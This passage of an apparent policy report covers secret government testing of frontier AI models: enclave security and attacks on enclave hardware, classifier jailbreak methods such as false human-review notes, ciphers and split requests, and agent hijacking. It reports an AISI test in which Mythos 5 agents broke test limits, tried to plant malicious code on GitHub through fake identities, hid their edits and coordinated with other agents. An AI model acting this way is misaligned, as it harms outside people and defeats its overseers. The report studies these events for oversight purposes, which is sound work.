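Intel excludes this kind of leak from the protections it promises for TDX. It replied in a security notice, *TDXRay* (2026), that software inside the enclave can prevent the leak if programmers follow Intel's guidance. Hornetz and colleagues built such a defence for one model, which makes memory use look the same whatever the prompt, and found the slowdown acceptable. They had told Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies about the problem in November 2025, nine months before Google announced its trials. *Double Blind Evals* doesn't discuss whether the Gemini software included a defence. AVERI might have been unable to check, because it could not read all of Google's code.

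Other flaws have been more severe. A five-month review by Intel and Google found five vulnerabilities in TDX, according to CRN's *Intel*. The worst would have let a machine's operator completely defeat the protection. Intel has fixed all five.

AMD's technology, which the 2024 pilot used, has had similar problems. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed an attack called Fabricked. Tom's Hardware reported that it let a malicious cloud company read and change everything in an enclave's memory. The attack could also forge attestations, so a customer who made all the right checks could still have sent data to an enclave the cloud company controlled.

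Manufacturers can usually repair flaws like these with new firmware, and testers can refuse any machine whose attestation shows an older version. But this helps only after someone has reported the flaw. Intelligence agencies look for unreported flaws, and a developer might reasonably wonder whether an agency that wants to test its model already knows of one. A tester might have the same worry about a developer that employs skilled security researchers or has a model that is very good at finding flaws.

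Attacks that require access to the hardware are harder to fix. One of these, TEE.fail, uses cheap equipment attached to a server's memory to extract attestation signing keys from Intel systems and other cryptographic keys from AMD systems. SecurityWeek reported that the attack also defeated the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can make an unprotected computer look like a genuine enclave. Neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix, according to SC Media.

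Who can enter the building therefore matters. If Google hosts the test, its data centre staff could in principle carry out a physical attack to read the questions, and if a government hosts it, officials could do the same to copy the weights. Guards, cameras and locked server racks would reduce the risk, but each side would have to trust whoever controlled them.

### Large models and long tests

The Gemini trial used one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model would need at least 13 such GPUs, and they would have to exchange data constantly while the model ran. H100s do not encrypt the direct links between them, so a secure test would have to send this data through the main processor, which is slower.

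NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs remove this obstacle by encrypting the direct links within a machine, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The largest models may still have to be spread over several machines, and the tester would then need an attestation from each one and encrypted connections between them. Trask and colleagues list this as their next step. Participants in the 2024 pilot also raised the risk that the timing of messages between many GPUs could reveal how a secret model is built.

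Longer tests are difficult for a different reason. AVERI could prepare the AILuminate prompts in advance because they were a fixed set, but an expert trying to get round a model's safeguards usually reads each answer before writing the next prompt. An enclave could allow this if both sides approved a simple chat program, because the prompts would be data and would not need the developer's approval. The tester's connection to the enclave would then stay open for hours or days, and the developer would want to limit how much data could leave through it, in case someone used it to copy the weights. A limit of 100 megabytes would let out more than 15 million words of answers but only a ten-thousandth of a one-terabyte model.

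The cyber test would be harder still, because the model has to attack a simulated control system rather than just answer questions. If the simulation ran inside the enclave, the developer would have to approve its code. The tester would want to hide much of that code because it contains the secret flaw. But the list of approved operations was designed for the mathematics inside AI models, and a simulated industrial network needs many other kinds of software, including programs that send messages. The developer could not easily tell whether a hidden program was sending messages within the simulation or outside it.

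The tester could keep the simulation on a government network and let the model in the enclave send it commands. The developer would not have to approve the simulation's code, but it would have to trust the tester to route the commands only to the simulation. The tester would need some assurance that nobody could read the commands in transit, since they might reveal how to exploit the flaw.

During such a test, the model would also write and run new programs that neither side had approved. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could make this safer, because if the model tried to change its own weights or break out of its permitted area, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the test would stop immediately. However, the attestation they describe records each layer of software as it loads. To catch a change made during the test, the enclave would also need a program that kept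 checking the software as it ran and that the model could not tamper with.

Officials would also have to decide whether an enclave on a commercial cloud is secure enough for classified material. The 2024 pilot used public data, and the Gemini trials used prompts that were private but apparently not classified, based on the published accounts. Officials could put the enclave in a cloud region already approved for secret work, where the staff have clearances. The enclave would then be a second layer of protection, and a flaw in it would expose the questions to cleared staff rather than the developer's ordinary engineers.

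## What is lost when the developer cannot watch

A developer that cannot watch a test may miss the chance to point out a mistake in how the testers are running the model, fix a weakness they have found, notice the model attacking a real computer, or spot a thief using the testers' account. The developer could do much of this, though not all, without reading the test.

### Help with running the test

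Anthropic has said it could have helped one outside evaluator more if it had known the evaluator's method. The complaint is reasonable because mistakes in running a test often make a model look weaker than it is. A model may fail a hacking task because the testers gave it a tool in an unfamiliar format or stopped it too early. AISI has found that an agent (a model that works through many steps using software tools) can show more ability when testers raise the cap on its computation. A developer watching the test might see that the model kept hitting the cap.

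But the developer could also recommend a cap beforehand, without seeing any of the tasks. Much of what testers need from a developer is information about the model, which the developer can give without learning anything about the test.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how much a developer can give government testers. The company provided versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, along with early versions of its filters. It also explained how the safeguards fitted together and shared a record of known weaknesses and the specific requests that its policy prohibited. The testers could see the score a classifier gave each attempt, so they knew when an attack was getting closer to working.

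Anthropic concluded that deeper access helped the testers find more sophisticated weaknesses. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also credits the access that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute. Neither Anthropic nor AISI compared these results with those of a test done without such access, and both had reason to present the partnership as a success. Still, a tester who knows how a filter works would plausibly need fewer attempts to beat it.

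*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts outside testers' access into three levels. With black-box access, a tester can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words, and may let the tester fine-tune the model. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and the developer's own test findings, and Hurel and her colleagues expect it to give the most accurate results. So a tester who wants to work without the developer's help may have to ask the developer for more confidential information.

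Documents can't replace all the developer's help. At critical times, Anthropic kept in daily contact with the government testers and held frequent technical discussions with them. Suppose the model keeps stopping halfway through the classified cyber test on a power company's control system. The testers may not know whether the model lacks the skill or their software has a fault. They could try to reproduce the problem with an invented control system and show that to the developer, but this would take time, and the fault might appear only in the secret task.

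### Repairs after a test

Developers can't fix a weakness they don't know about. In July 2025, CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two new ones, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined them with agent hijacking, which means tricking an agent into following an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The proof-of-concept attack worked about 50% of the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

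OpenAI was able to fix the flaws within one business day because CAISI explained how the attack worked. If CAISI had reported only the 50% success rate, OpenAI would have known it had a problem but not where to look. CAISI also had little reason to keep the details secret, since the flaws were in OpenAI's product.

The government testers also found several ways past Anthropic's classifiers. One added a note falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the text. Others disguised a harmful request with a cipher or broke it into pieces that looked harmless. The testers built a program that automatically improved a weak attack until it became a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer many different forbidden requests. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses one by one, but another universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards.

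From May to August 2025, AISI worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. According to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, OpenAI supplied prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its internal safety monitoring models.

To make repairs like these, a developer needs to know how an attack works, but often doesn't need to know the question the tester used it on. If a tester uses a cipher to get a secret question about a nerve agent past a filter, the tester can show the developer the same cipher on a less sensitive question that the filter should also block.

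A developer needs less detail when the finding is about what the model can do. It has to know the subject and seriousness of the danger so that it can strengthen its filters, limit who can use the model, or delay the release. In the cyber test, officials could say that the model can attack industrial control equipment without naming the manufacturer or the flaw. The developer could then build a filter using publicly known flaws in similar equipment. It couldn't check whether the filter stopped the secret attack, but the testers could, by repeating the test with the filter on.

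Testers can help a developer fix its safeguards only if there is time to go back and forth. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team (staff who simulate attacks on AI systems), told The New York Times in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that after his team shares a problem, the company tries to fix it and reports back. The team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. In September 2026, Anthropic left AISI out of the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1. AISI could still look for weaknesses later, but as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out, it had missed the period when Anthropic could change the safeguards before launch.

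### AISI's accident in July 2026

A developer that can see a test might also stop an accident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent tries to break into, and ran seven models a total of 122 times. The testers had given the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

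In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 runs, took 17 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. An agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

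Mistakes in the test probably contributed. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going outside the limits. But agents sometimes went outside the limits even with correct instructions.

AISI's own security team noticed the problem about three days after the activity began on July 25. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran, but on the morning of July 28 its general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

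It is not publicly known whether Anthropic or OpenAI could see the traffic. If the models ran on the developers' servers, as is usual, the agents' commands passed through machines the developers controlled. A command to post on GitHub would have been readable on those machines, even though the connection to GitHub came from AISI's computers. But AISI has not said whether the companies logged the sessions, and it does not mention a warning from either.

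The Indian Express reported in *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) that Anthropic later said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. This suggests that those systems were not monitoring AISI's test. Anthropic later had at least part of the transcript, because it restarted the agent from a point in it. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Anthropic could have got the transcript from its own logs or from AISI.

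### Whether a developer would have noticed sooner

Anthropic's claim is plausible, but developers have also missed accidents in tests they could see. In the same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test it was running internally and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic found three cases of its models reaching real systems only when it reviewed more than 141,000 past test runs, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them.

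OpenAI's monitoring has since improved. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI tried its new system on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. The system could have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In September, when a model found a way onto the live internet from a supposedly isolated environment, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. If AISI had been alerted that quickly in July, it might have stopped the agents days earlier.

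Some of OpenAI's monitoring would be difficult for a tester to copy, such as the probes that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. Using them requires access to that activity while the model is running, so a tester with only an API account would depend on the developer to run them. An agency with its own copy of the model could run them without the developer seeing the test, but the developer would have to supply the probes.

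OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now monitors its strongest models in most places where they run, including most external settings. A government tester should therefore ask whether this monitoring covers its account. Monitoring by OpenAI makes the test less private, but without it the tester has to do the monitoring.

### What AISI changed

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the accident. On October 1, in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that it had made three changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber security agency:

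- It put tighter controls on agents' internet access. In its August report, AISI had said it would require staff to justify such access each time instead of allowing it by default.
- It introduced monitoring of tests as they run. The August plan was for a system that could flag or block an action outside the limits as it happened.
- It reassessed how it designs tests and their environments, on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task.

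AISI could then resume most of its testing. These changes are the best reply to the argument that developers must watch to prevent accidents, because AISI can make them all without showing the developer any test questions. But they were slow to put in place. The riskiest tests stopped for about two months, and AISI called this only the first phase of the work.

Clearer instructions would not have been enough. AISI later looked for the same behaviour in a simulation, where the agents could not reach real systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to specify exactly which parts of the environment it could attack.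 The main weakness of this experiment is that a model may behave differently if it notices that it is in a simulation.

The Australian government's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, also warns testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends short-lived login credentials that testers can revoke, and tells them to practise emergency shutdowns. A tester on a secret network could follow this advice too.

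### Theft and misuse by testers

The developer may also want to watch for theft or misuse of the model by the testers or by someone who has broken into the testers' systems. Hurel and her colleagues wrote their framework for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all and identified seven categories of risk from giving outsiders access.

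| Risk | What could happen | Would reading the test help the developer notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights, or uses a large number of the model's answers to train an imitation. | Sometimes. The volume of requests may already give away an attempt at imitation. |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to make a similar one. | Rarely. The risk comes mostly from what the developer hands over. |
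| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example by corrupting its training data or its safety controls. | Rarely. Comparing hashes would show a change to the weights. |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets round the model's safeguards. | Yes, but testers do this as part of their job. |
| Accidental exposure | Someone leaks the model or information about it by mistake. | Rarely. |
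| Credential compromise | Someone steals a tester's login. | Sometimes. A login from an unusual place may be a clearer sign. |
| Access persistence | A tester's access stays open after the agreed period, and someone exploits it. | No. The developer can set an end date. |

The first two columns follow the taskforce's categories, and the last is a judgement about how each risk would apply to a government test. That judgement suggests that developers can manage most of these risks by limiting what they hand over and watching metadata.

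A stolen login to a model with reduced safeguards is probably the hardest case. A thief might ask the model how to make a weapon, but a tester would too, so the developer might not be able to tell them apart even if it read every word. The developer would do better to accept requests only from the testers' own computers and to close the account between sessions.

Watching requests would help even less if the testers had the weights. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Anyone who downloaded them could run the model without Meta seeing anything.

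The taskforce's work is only an indirect guide to government testing, because it covered private testing companies and independent researchers but excluded government regulators and law enforcement. Hurel and colleagues also point out that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their real-world examples don't necessarily involve outside testers. Google, which supported the project, is a developer and so has an interest in how people weigh the risks of outside access, although the paper argues for managing these risks rather than a blanket restriction.

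### Alarms that reveal no content

A developer could get some of the benefits of watching from an automatic alarm that reports a problem without showing the text. The systems that OpenAI and Anthropic have designed for business customers work roughly like this, but they detect misuse, and nearly everything in a cyber test looks like misuse. An alarm for testers would have to detect something else, such as a connection to an address outside the agreed list.

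The alert that exposed AISI's accident was for data leaving through Tor, which the monitoring could detect without anyone reading what the agent had written. An alarm on the first unexpected connection to GitHub might have come sooner, but the agents' legitimate downloads could also have set it off.

False alarms matter because someone has to look into each one. Suppose an alarm system had been running on AISI's 122 runs, and had caught 9 of the 10 bad ones and wrongly flagged a tenth of the other 112. It would have gone off about 20 times, and about 11 of those alarms would have been false. If the developer investigated them, it would read parts of about 11 runs in which nothing had gone wrong. It would be better for the tester to investigate and tell the developer only how many alarms there were, when they went off and what the tester concluded. The developer would then have to trust that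 conclusion, though it could agree with the tester in advance that certain alarms stop the test automatically.

### Logs opened only after an incident

Another compromise is to keep a full record that nobody at the developer can read unless something goes wrong. This conflicts with zero data retention, which would leave investigators no log to examine. The government could keep the log itself, or the two sides could encrypt it so that opening it requires a key from each.

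The developer and the tester would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an incident, because a developer deciding alone could open the log whenever it was curious, and a tester deciding alone could hide its own mistakes. A complaint from an outside organisation or a connection to an unapproved address would be harder for either side to dispute. They could also let a third party read the log first. After the July accident, AISI said it intended to have METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, carry out an independent review.

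The log may contain secrets that were never in the test questions. In an experiment published in April 2026, AISI ran an open-source agent in an isolated sandbox on its research platform. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. If an agent did the same on a classified network, its log could reveal far more than the test questions would. Investigators should therefore open only the part of the log that bears on the incident.

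Many investigations could begin without anyone opening the log. The SC Media commentary proposes that testing companies keep a dated record of each run, listing the version of the test software, the permitted internet access, the approved targets, and the model and safeguards used. If someone later found a fault, the tester could check which runs it had affected and notify those customers. The proposal is for businesses that pay for tests, but it would also suit a government test. The developer could learn that a run had used the wrong network settings without seeing any test questions, although the list of targets might also be secret.

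### A cleared contact and delayed findings

The developer could also appoint someone with a security clearance for the testers to call in an emergency. In the cyber test, the testers could have told this contact that the model was trying to leave the simulation. The contact could then have helped them work out why, and had colleagues shut down the account without telling those colleagues about the secret flaw. The contact wouldn't have to watch the test, and so would learn much less than a cleared employee who ran the servers. But one person may not know enough about the model to help, and could consult colleagues only in general terms. The developer would also hear nothing until the testers noticed the problem, which took about three days in AISI's case.

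Testers can also share their findings in stages. Security researchers often tell a software company about a flaw privately and give it time to fix the flaw before publishing the details. In September 2025, AISI and the NCSC published a study of how far cyber security practices like this could work for AI safeguards. A government tester with a classified question might have to delay telling the developer as well as the public. In the cyber test, officials could warn the developer at once that the model can attack industrial equipment, but describe the attack only after the equipment's manufacturer had fixed the flaw.

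If the repair took six months and the government received the model 30 days before its planned release, the developer would learn the details about five months after release. Until then, the early warning would let the developer restrict requests about industrial equipment, but a broad restriction might also block engineers trying to protect power stations. For a flaw like those in ChatGPT Agent, even a short delay would leave users at risk for no good reason. Once the developer had the full details of a task, the testers would have to write a new task for later models.

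## Who controls the secret tests, and why companies and officials distrust each other

A developer that can read a government test can check whether the testers ran the model properly, whether the score matches the answers, and whether officials used the model for anything besides testing. If officials hide the test, only they can check these things.

Suppose officials finish the classified cyber test on a power company's control system, tell the developer that its model can attack industrial equipment, and ask it to delay the release by two months. The developer can't tell whether the model did this, whether a fault in the testers' software distorted the result, or whether someone in government wanted the delay for another reason. It also can't tell whether officials stopped using the model when the test ended. A developer therefore has to trust the government more when a test is hidden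 from it, and a series of disputes in 2026 made that harder.

### What each side fears

Officials worry that a company will watch their tests, tune its model to the questions, or build in restrictions that stop the model from doing what they ask. The worry about restrictions is the best documented, since Claude has refused requests from government users. In the one case courts have examined, however, Anthropic could not see how the Department of War used its model. Models have memorised public tests, but there is no public evidence that a developer has trained a model on a government's private test.

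Companies may also keep their best models out of the tests, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*. The institute, which supports the Trump administration, estimates that in early 2026 developers' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. The June executive order on early access covers models that a company plans to release, so a stronger model that stays in-house could escape review. The institute wants developers to disclose any model that matches or beats their best, even if it is unfinished. The framework that officials completed in August seems to take the opposite approach. Nolan reported that officials told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. Testers then don't have to repeat their work on a finished version, but they learn little about what a company is using internally.

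Companies fear that officials will leak their secrets, delay their releases, or use a bad finding against them in some other dispute. Delay can be expensive. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's lawsuit to obtain the framework's text, alleges that developers had been releasing new models every few weeks or months. If a company released one every three months, a 30-day review would take up a third of the time between releases. Two leading companies were also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, which would make an unexpected delay more costly.

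### The NSA as judge and user

Companies also have reason to worry that officials who get a model for testing will use it for their own work. The NSA helps write the classified benchmark for hacking ability, and its director decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists criticises this arrangement because no one with the right expertise outside the agency can catch its mistakes.

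The NSA also has uses for a model that is good at hacking. If the model found an unknown flaw in foreign equipment during a test, the developer might expect officials to report it to the manufacturer, while the agency might prefer to exploit it. The agency would also have a reason to rate such a model as dangerous if it wanted to keep the model to itself for longer. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done either.

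The line between testing and use was unclear from the start. The America First Policy Institute says early access under the June order is meant to help the government strengthen its own networks, which is using the model rather than testing it. The institute also calls hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos 5 "must-haves" for national security agencies, and gives this as a reason for the NSA to have access to unreleased models. When Anthropic and intelligence agencies ran Mythos on classified systems, they both tested the model and got a list of flaws to repair.

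There is a good argument for giving the NSA both jobs, because people who break into networks for a living are well placed to judge whether a model can do it, and few civilian officials have that experience. The agency could reduce the conflict by using separate teams and closing the testers' accounts on a fixed date, but the public doesn't know whether it does. Under the order, the government's access should come with terms on "use", but the framework that would contain those terms is secret.

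### The "supply chain risk" label

The year's first major dispute was about how the military could use a model, not about testing. Before the dispute, the government had shown considerable trust in Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company had received a top secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting, and the Department of War had awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

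In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to drop those too. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national security. President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology more than an hour before the deadline, and Hegseth issued the formal supply chain risk determination on March 3.

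The administration argued that the military cannot depend on a supplier that decides which lawful tasks its product will do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that keeping control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the D.C. Circuit accepted a similar argument in September when it upheld one version of the supply chain risk label, although the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions.

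The California court, which had struck down a parallel label in August, was much more critical of the government's motives. It found that after the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could secretly access its deployed models, "trust" was the only remaining reason specific to Anthropic. Officials said they could not trust the company partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The court held that the label was unlawful retaliation for criticism. It also noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential days before calling it a danger, and that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos.

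Neither ruling is final. Seventeen former national security officials asked the full D.C. Circuit in October to reconsider, warning that companies would hesitate to build in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a label (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On November 18, the administration opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to one, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

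The case matters for testing because testers rely on companies to be frank. The D.C. Circuit's majority cited Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude. A developer that fully describes its safeguards to officials, as Anthropic did for CAISI and AISI in 2025, may now wonder whether another department will use the information against it. Officials, meanwhile, now have a real example of a supplier that refused.

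### CAISI's director and its public reports

In April the White House asked the new head of CAISI, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after only days in the job. Some officials thought this stemmed from the dispute with Anthropic, according to the Hindustan Times. Other developers might not want someone with recent ties to a competitor to see their unreleased models, but officials could have considered this before the appointment. Much of the expertise in testing these models is at the companies that build them, so a government that rules out people who have worked there will have fewer candidates.

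In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the new executive order into effect. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for testing to give more weight to security. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. Other officials were unhappy because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

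OpenAI called for CAISI to have more money and responsibility. As a civilian agency, CAISI could share its findings with the public and other researchers. Analysts told the Hindustan Times that this sharing would probably stop if security agencies gained more control. David Sacks, a White House adviser, worried that overzealous testing could slow releases, whoever ran it.

When CAISI published its assessments, a company could compare CAISI's account of its model with its own experience and see whether CAISI treated its competitors the same way. Without them, a developer has only the findings that officials give it in private. Officials had finished the framework that the order called for by the start of August, so the work of carrying out the order is a weaker explanation for why CAISI had still not resumed publishing in November.

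### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic not to provide its two strongest public models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Fable is a version of Mythos with weaker abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, and the company responded by cutting off all users. Protect Democracy alleges that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and that the government had never before used this export-control power to restrict access to an AI model.

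Lutnick reportedly acted after learning that users could get past the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Officials also feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence could use the models. On June 26 the Commerce Department restored access for selected partners, citing progress on the safeguards, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. The America First Policy Institute saw the episode as a sign that the administration took the danger seriously.

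The worry was reasonable, and findings about a dangerous model ought to have consequences. But government testers routinely look for this kind of weakness and have found several. If a single jailbreak can take a product off the market within hours, a developer has a reason to give testers less help finding the next one. A published rule on which weaknesses were serious enough for a ban would have made the risk easier to judge.

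Later in June, according to Protect Democracy, OpenAI privately agreed with the government to limit its newest models to partners that officials had vetted. Whether OpenAI thought it could refuse is not public.

### A framework that only companies can read

The framework for early access was meant to set rules, but officials decided not to publish it. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. On August 3 an unnamed official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone.

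Nolan reported that the document covers models whose weights are not public, that match the best available, and that pose a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either of the last two conditions. A company could therefore read the document and not know whether its model was covered. Smaller developers, most of which were not at the briefing, feared that customers would prefer models that looked government-approved.

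People with different political views criticised the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter AI rules, called it a rulebook that couldn't work if only the companies had read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, wanted a civilian agency to do the job in public view.

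According to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, the administration presented the June order as consistent with its preference for deregulation. Participation is officially voluntary, but developers may find that less reassuring after the export controls, because they know the government can act against a company without its agreement.

A tester has good reasons to hide the questions, and perhaps the exact score at which a model counts as dangerous, since a developer could aim just below it. Those reasons don't justify hiding who may use the model, for how long and for what purpose. In 2015 the EPA refused to describe its extra emissions tests to carmakers, but the legal limits on emissions remained public.

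### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued on September 1. The group said it was asking only for the rules, the participants and the legal authority, not for the classified benchmark or its thresholds. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argued that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress.

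In September the two sides agreed on a narrower list of documents. The administration then declined to produce them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of October 30, the government said it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised the list that came with the letter:

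| Records withheld | Pages | Main reasons the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged internal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | Privileged internal advice |
| 28 emails and letters telling developers which "trusted partners" could have early access, from June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

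The government said that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security". This claim is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August, because the national security exemption protects only properly classified information. Officials may have classified the framework later, or the official may have been wrong.

The government has a better argument for hiding the trusted partners' names. It says that the names come from confidential customer lists that developers submitted, and that publishing them would show hackers which companies had early access to a powerful model.

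The list of withheld records shows that officials were already clearing partners for early access in June, before the framework was finished. The only record on it about the framework's legal authority is a draft from May, more than a week before the president signed the order. As of early November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons for withholding the records.

### CAISI and the White House in November

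By November CAISI had no permanent director. The person who took over after April's dismissal had resigned within months, and the head of its parent institute, NIST, was also running the centre. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that, according to two former officials, the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

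Critics feared that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Anthropic had experienced the opposite earlier in the year. Both fears arise because political officials who control the results can be too harsh on a company they dislike or too gentle on one they favour, and a secret test makes either harder to notice. Defenders said that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

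The administration has also put security officials in charge of AI policy more broadly. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the president's new Super Intelligence Force. Its members include Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's risk memo on Anthropic. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that these appointments frame model safety as a matter for executive secrecy, at the expense of privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. Anthropic may wonder how a group that includes Michael would treat the results of its tests.

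### How Britain differs

Britain's AISI also depends on voluntary agreements and keeps its test questions private, but it publishes much more, including how it tests models, how it got past companies' safeguards, and what it found. After its cyber test went wrong in July 2026, it published an incident report within weeks, so outsiders could judge whether its later repairs addressed the faults.

The difference may have more to do with power than with a commitment to openness. AISI cannot take a model off the market, and a developer that tells it about a weakness doesn't directly risk an American export ban or the loss of Pentagon contracts. That probably makes companies more willing to cooperate and AISI freer to publish. But AISI also has little leverage over a company that leaves it out of pre-release testing, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

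Publication has limits in Britain too, since AISI works with the intelligence agencies and readers of its reports can't tell what it left out. It is also unclear whether Britain can rely on American tests instead. In August, Axios could not find out whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner under the American framework.

### Neutral assessors and accredited testers

One proposed remedy is to have someone other than the NSA check the results. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, recommends federally funded research centres. Government agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors examine the security of cloud services.

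This would give developers a second opinion on whether a model had passed the threshold. In the cyber test, the research centre could rerun the attack to check whether a fault in the testers' software had caused the result. But under the proposal, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors, and several already work for the department. The centres would therefore be more independent of developers than of the agency whose work they were checking, and a developer with a grievance against the department might not consider them neutral.

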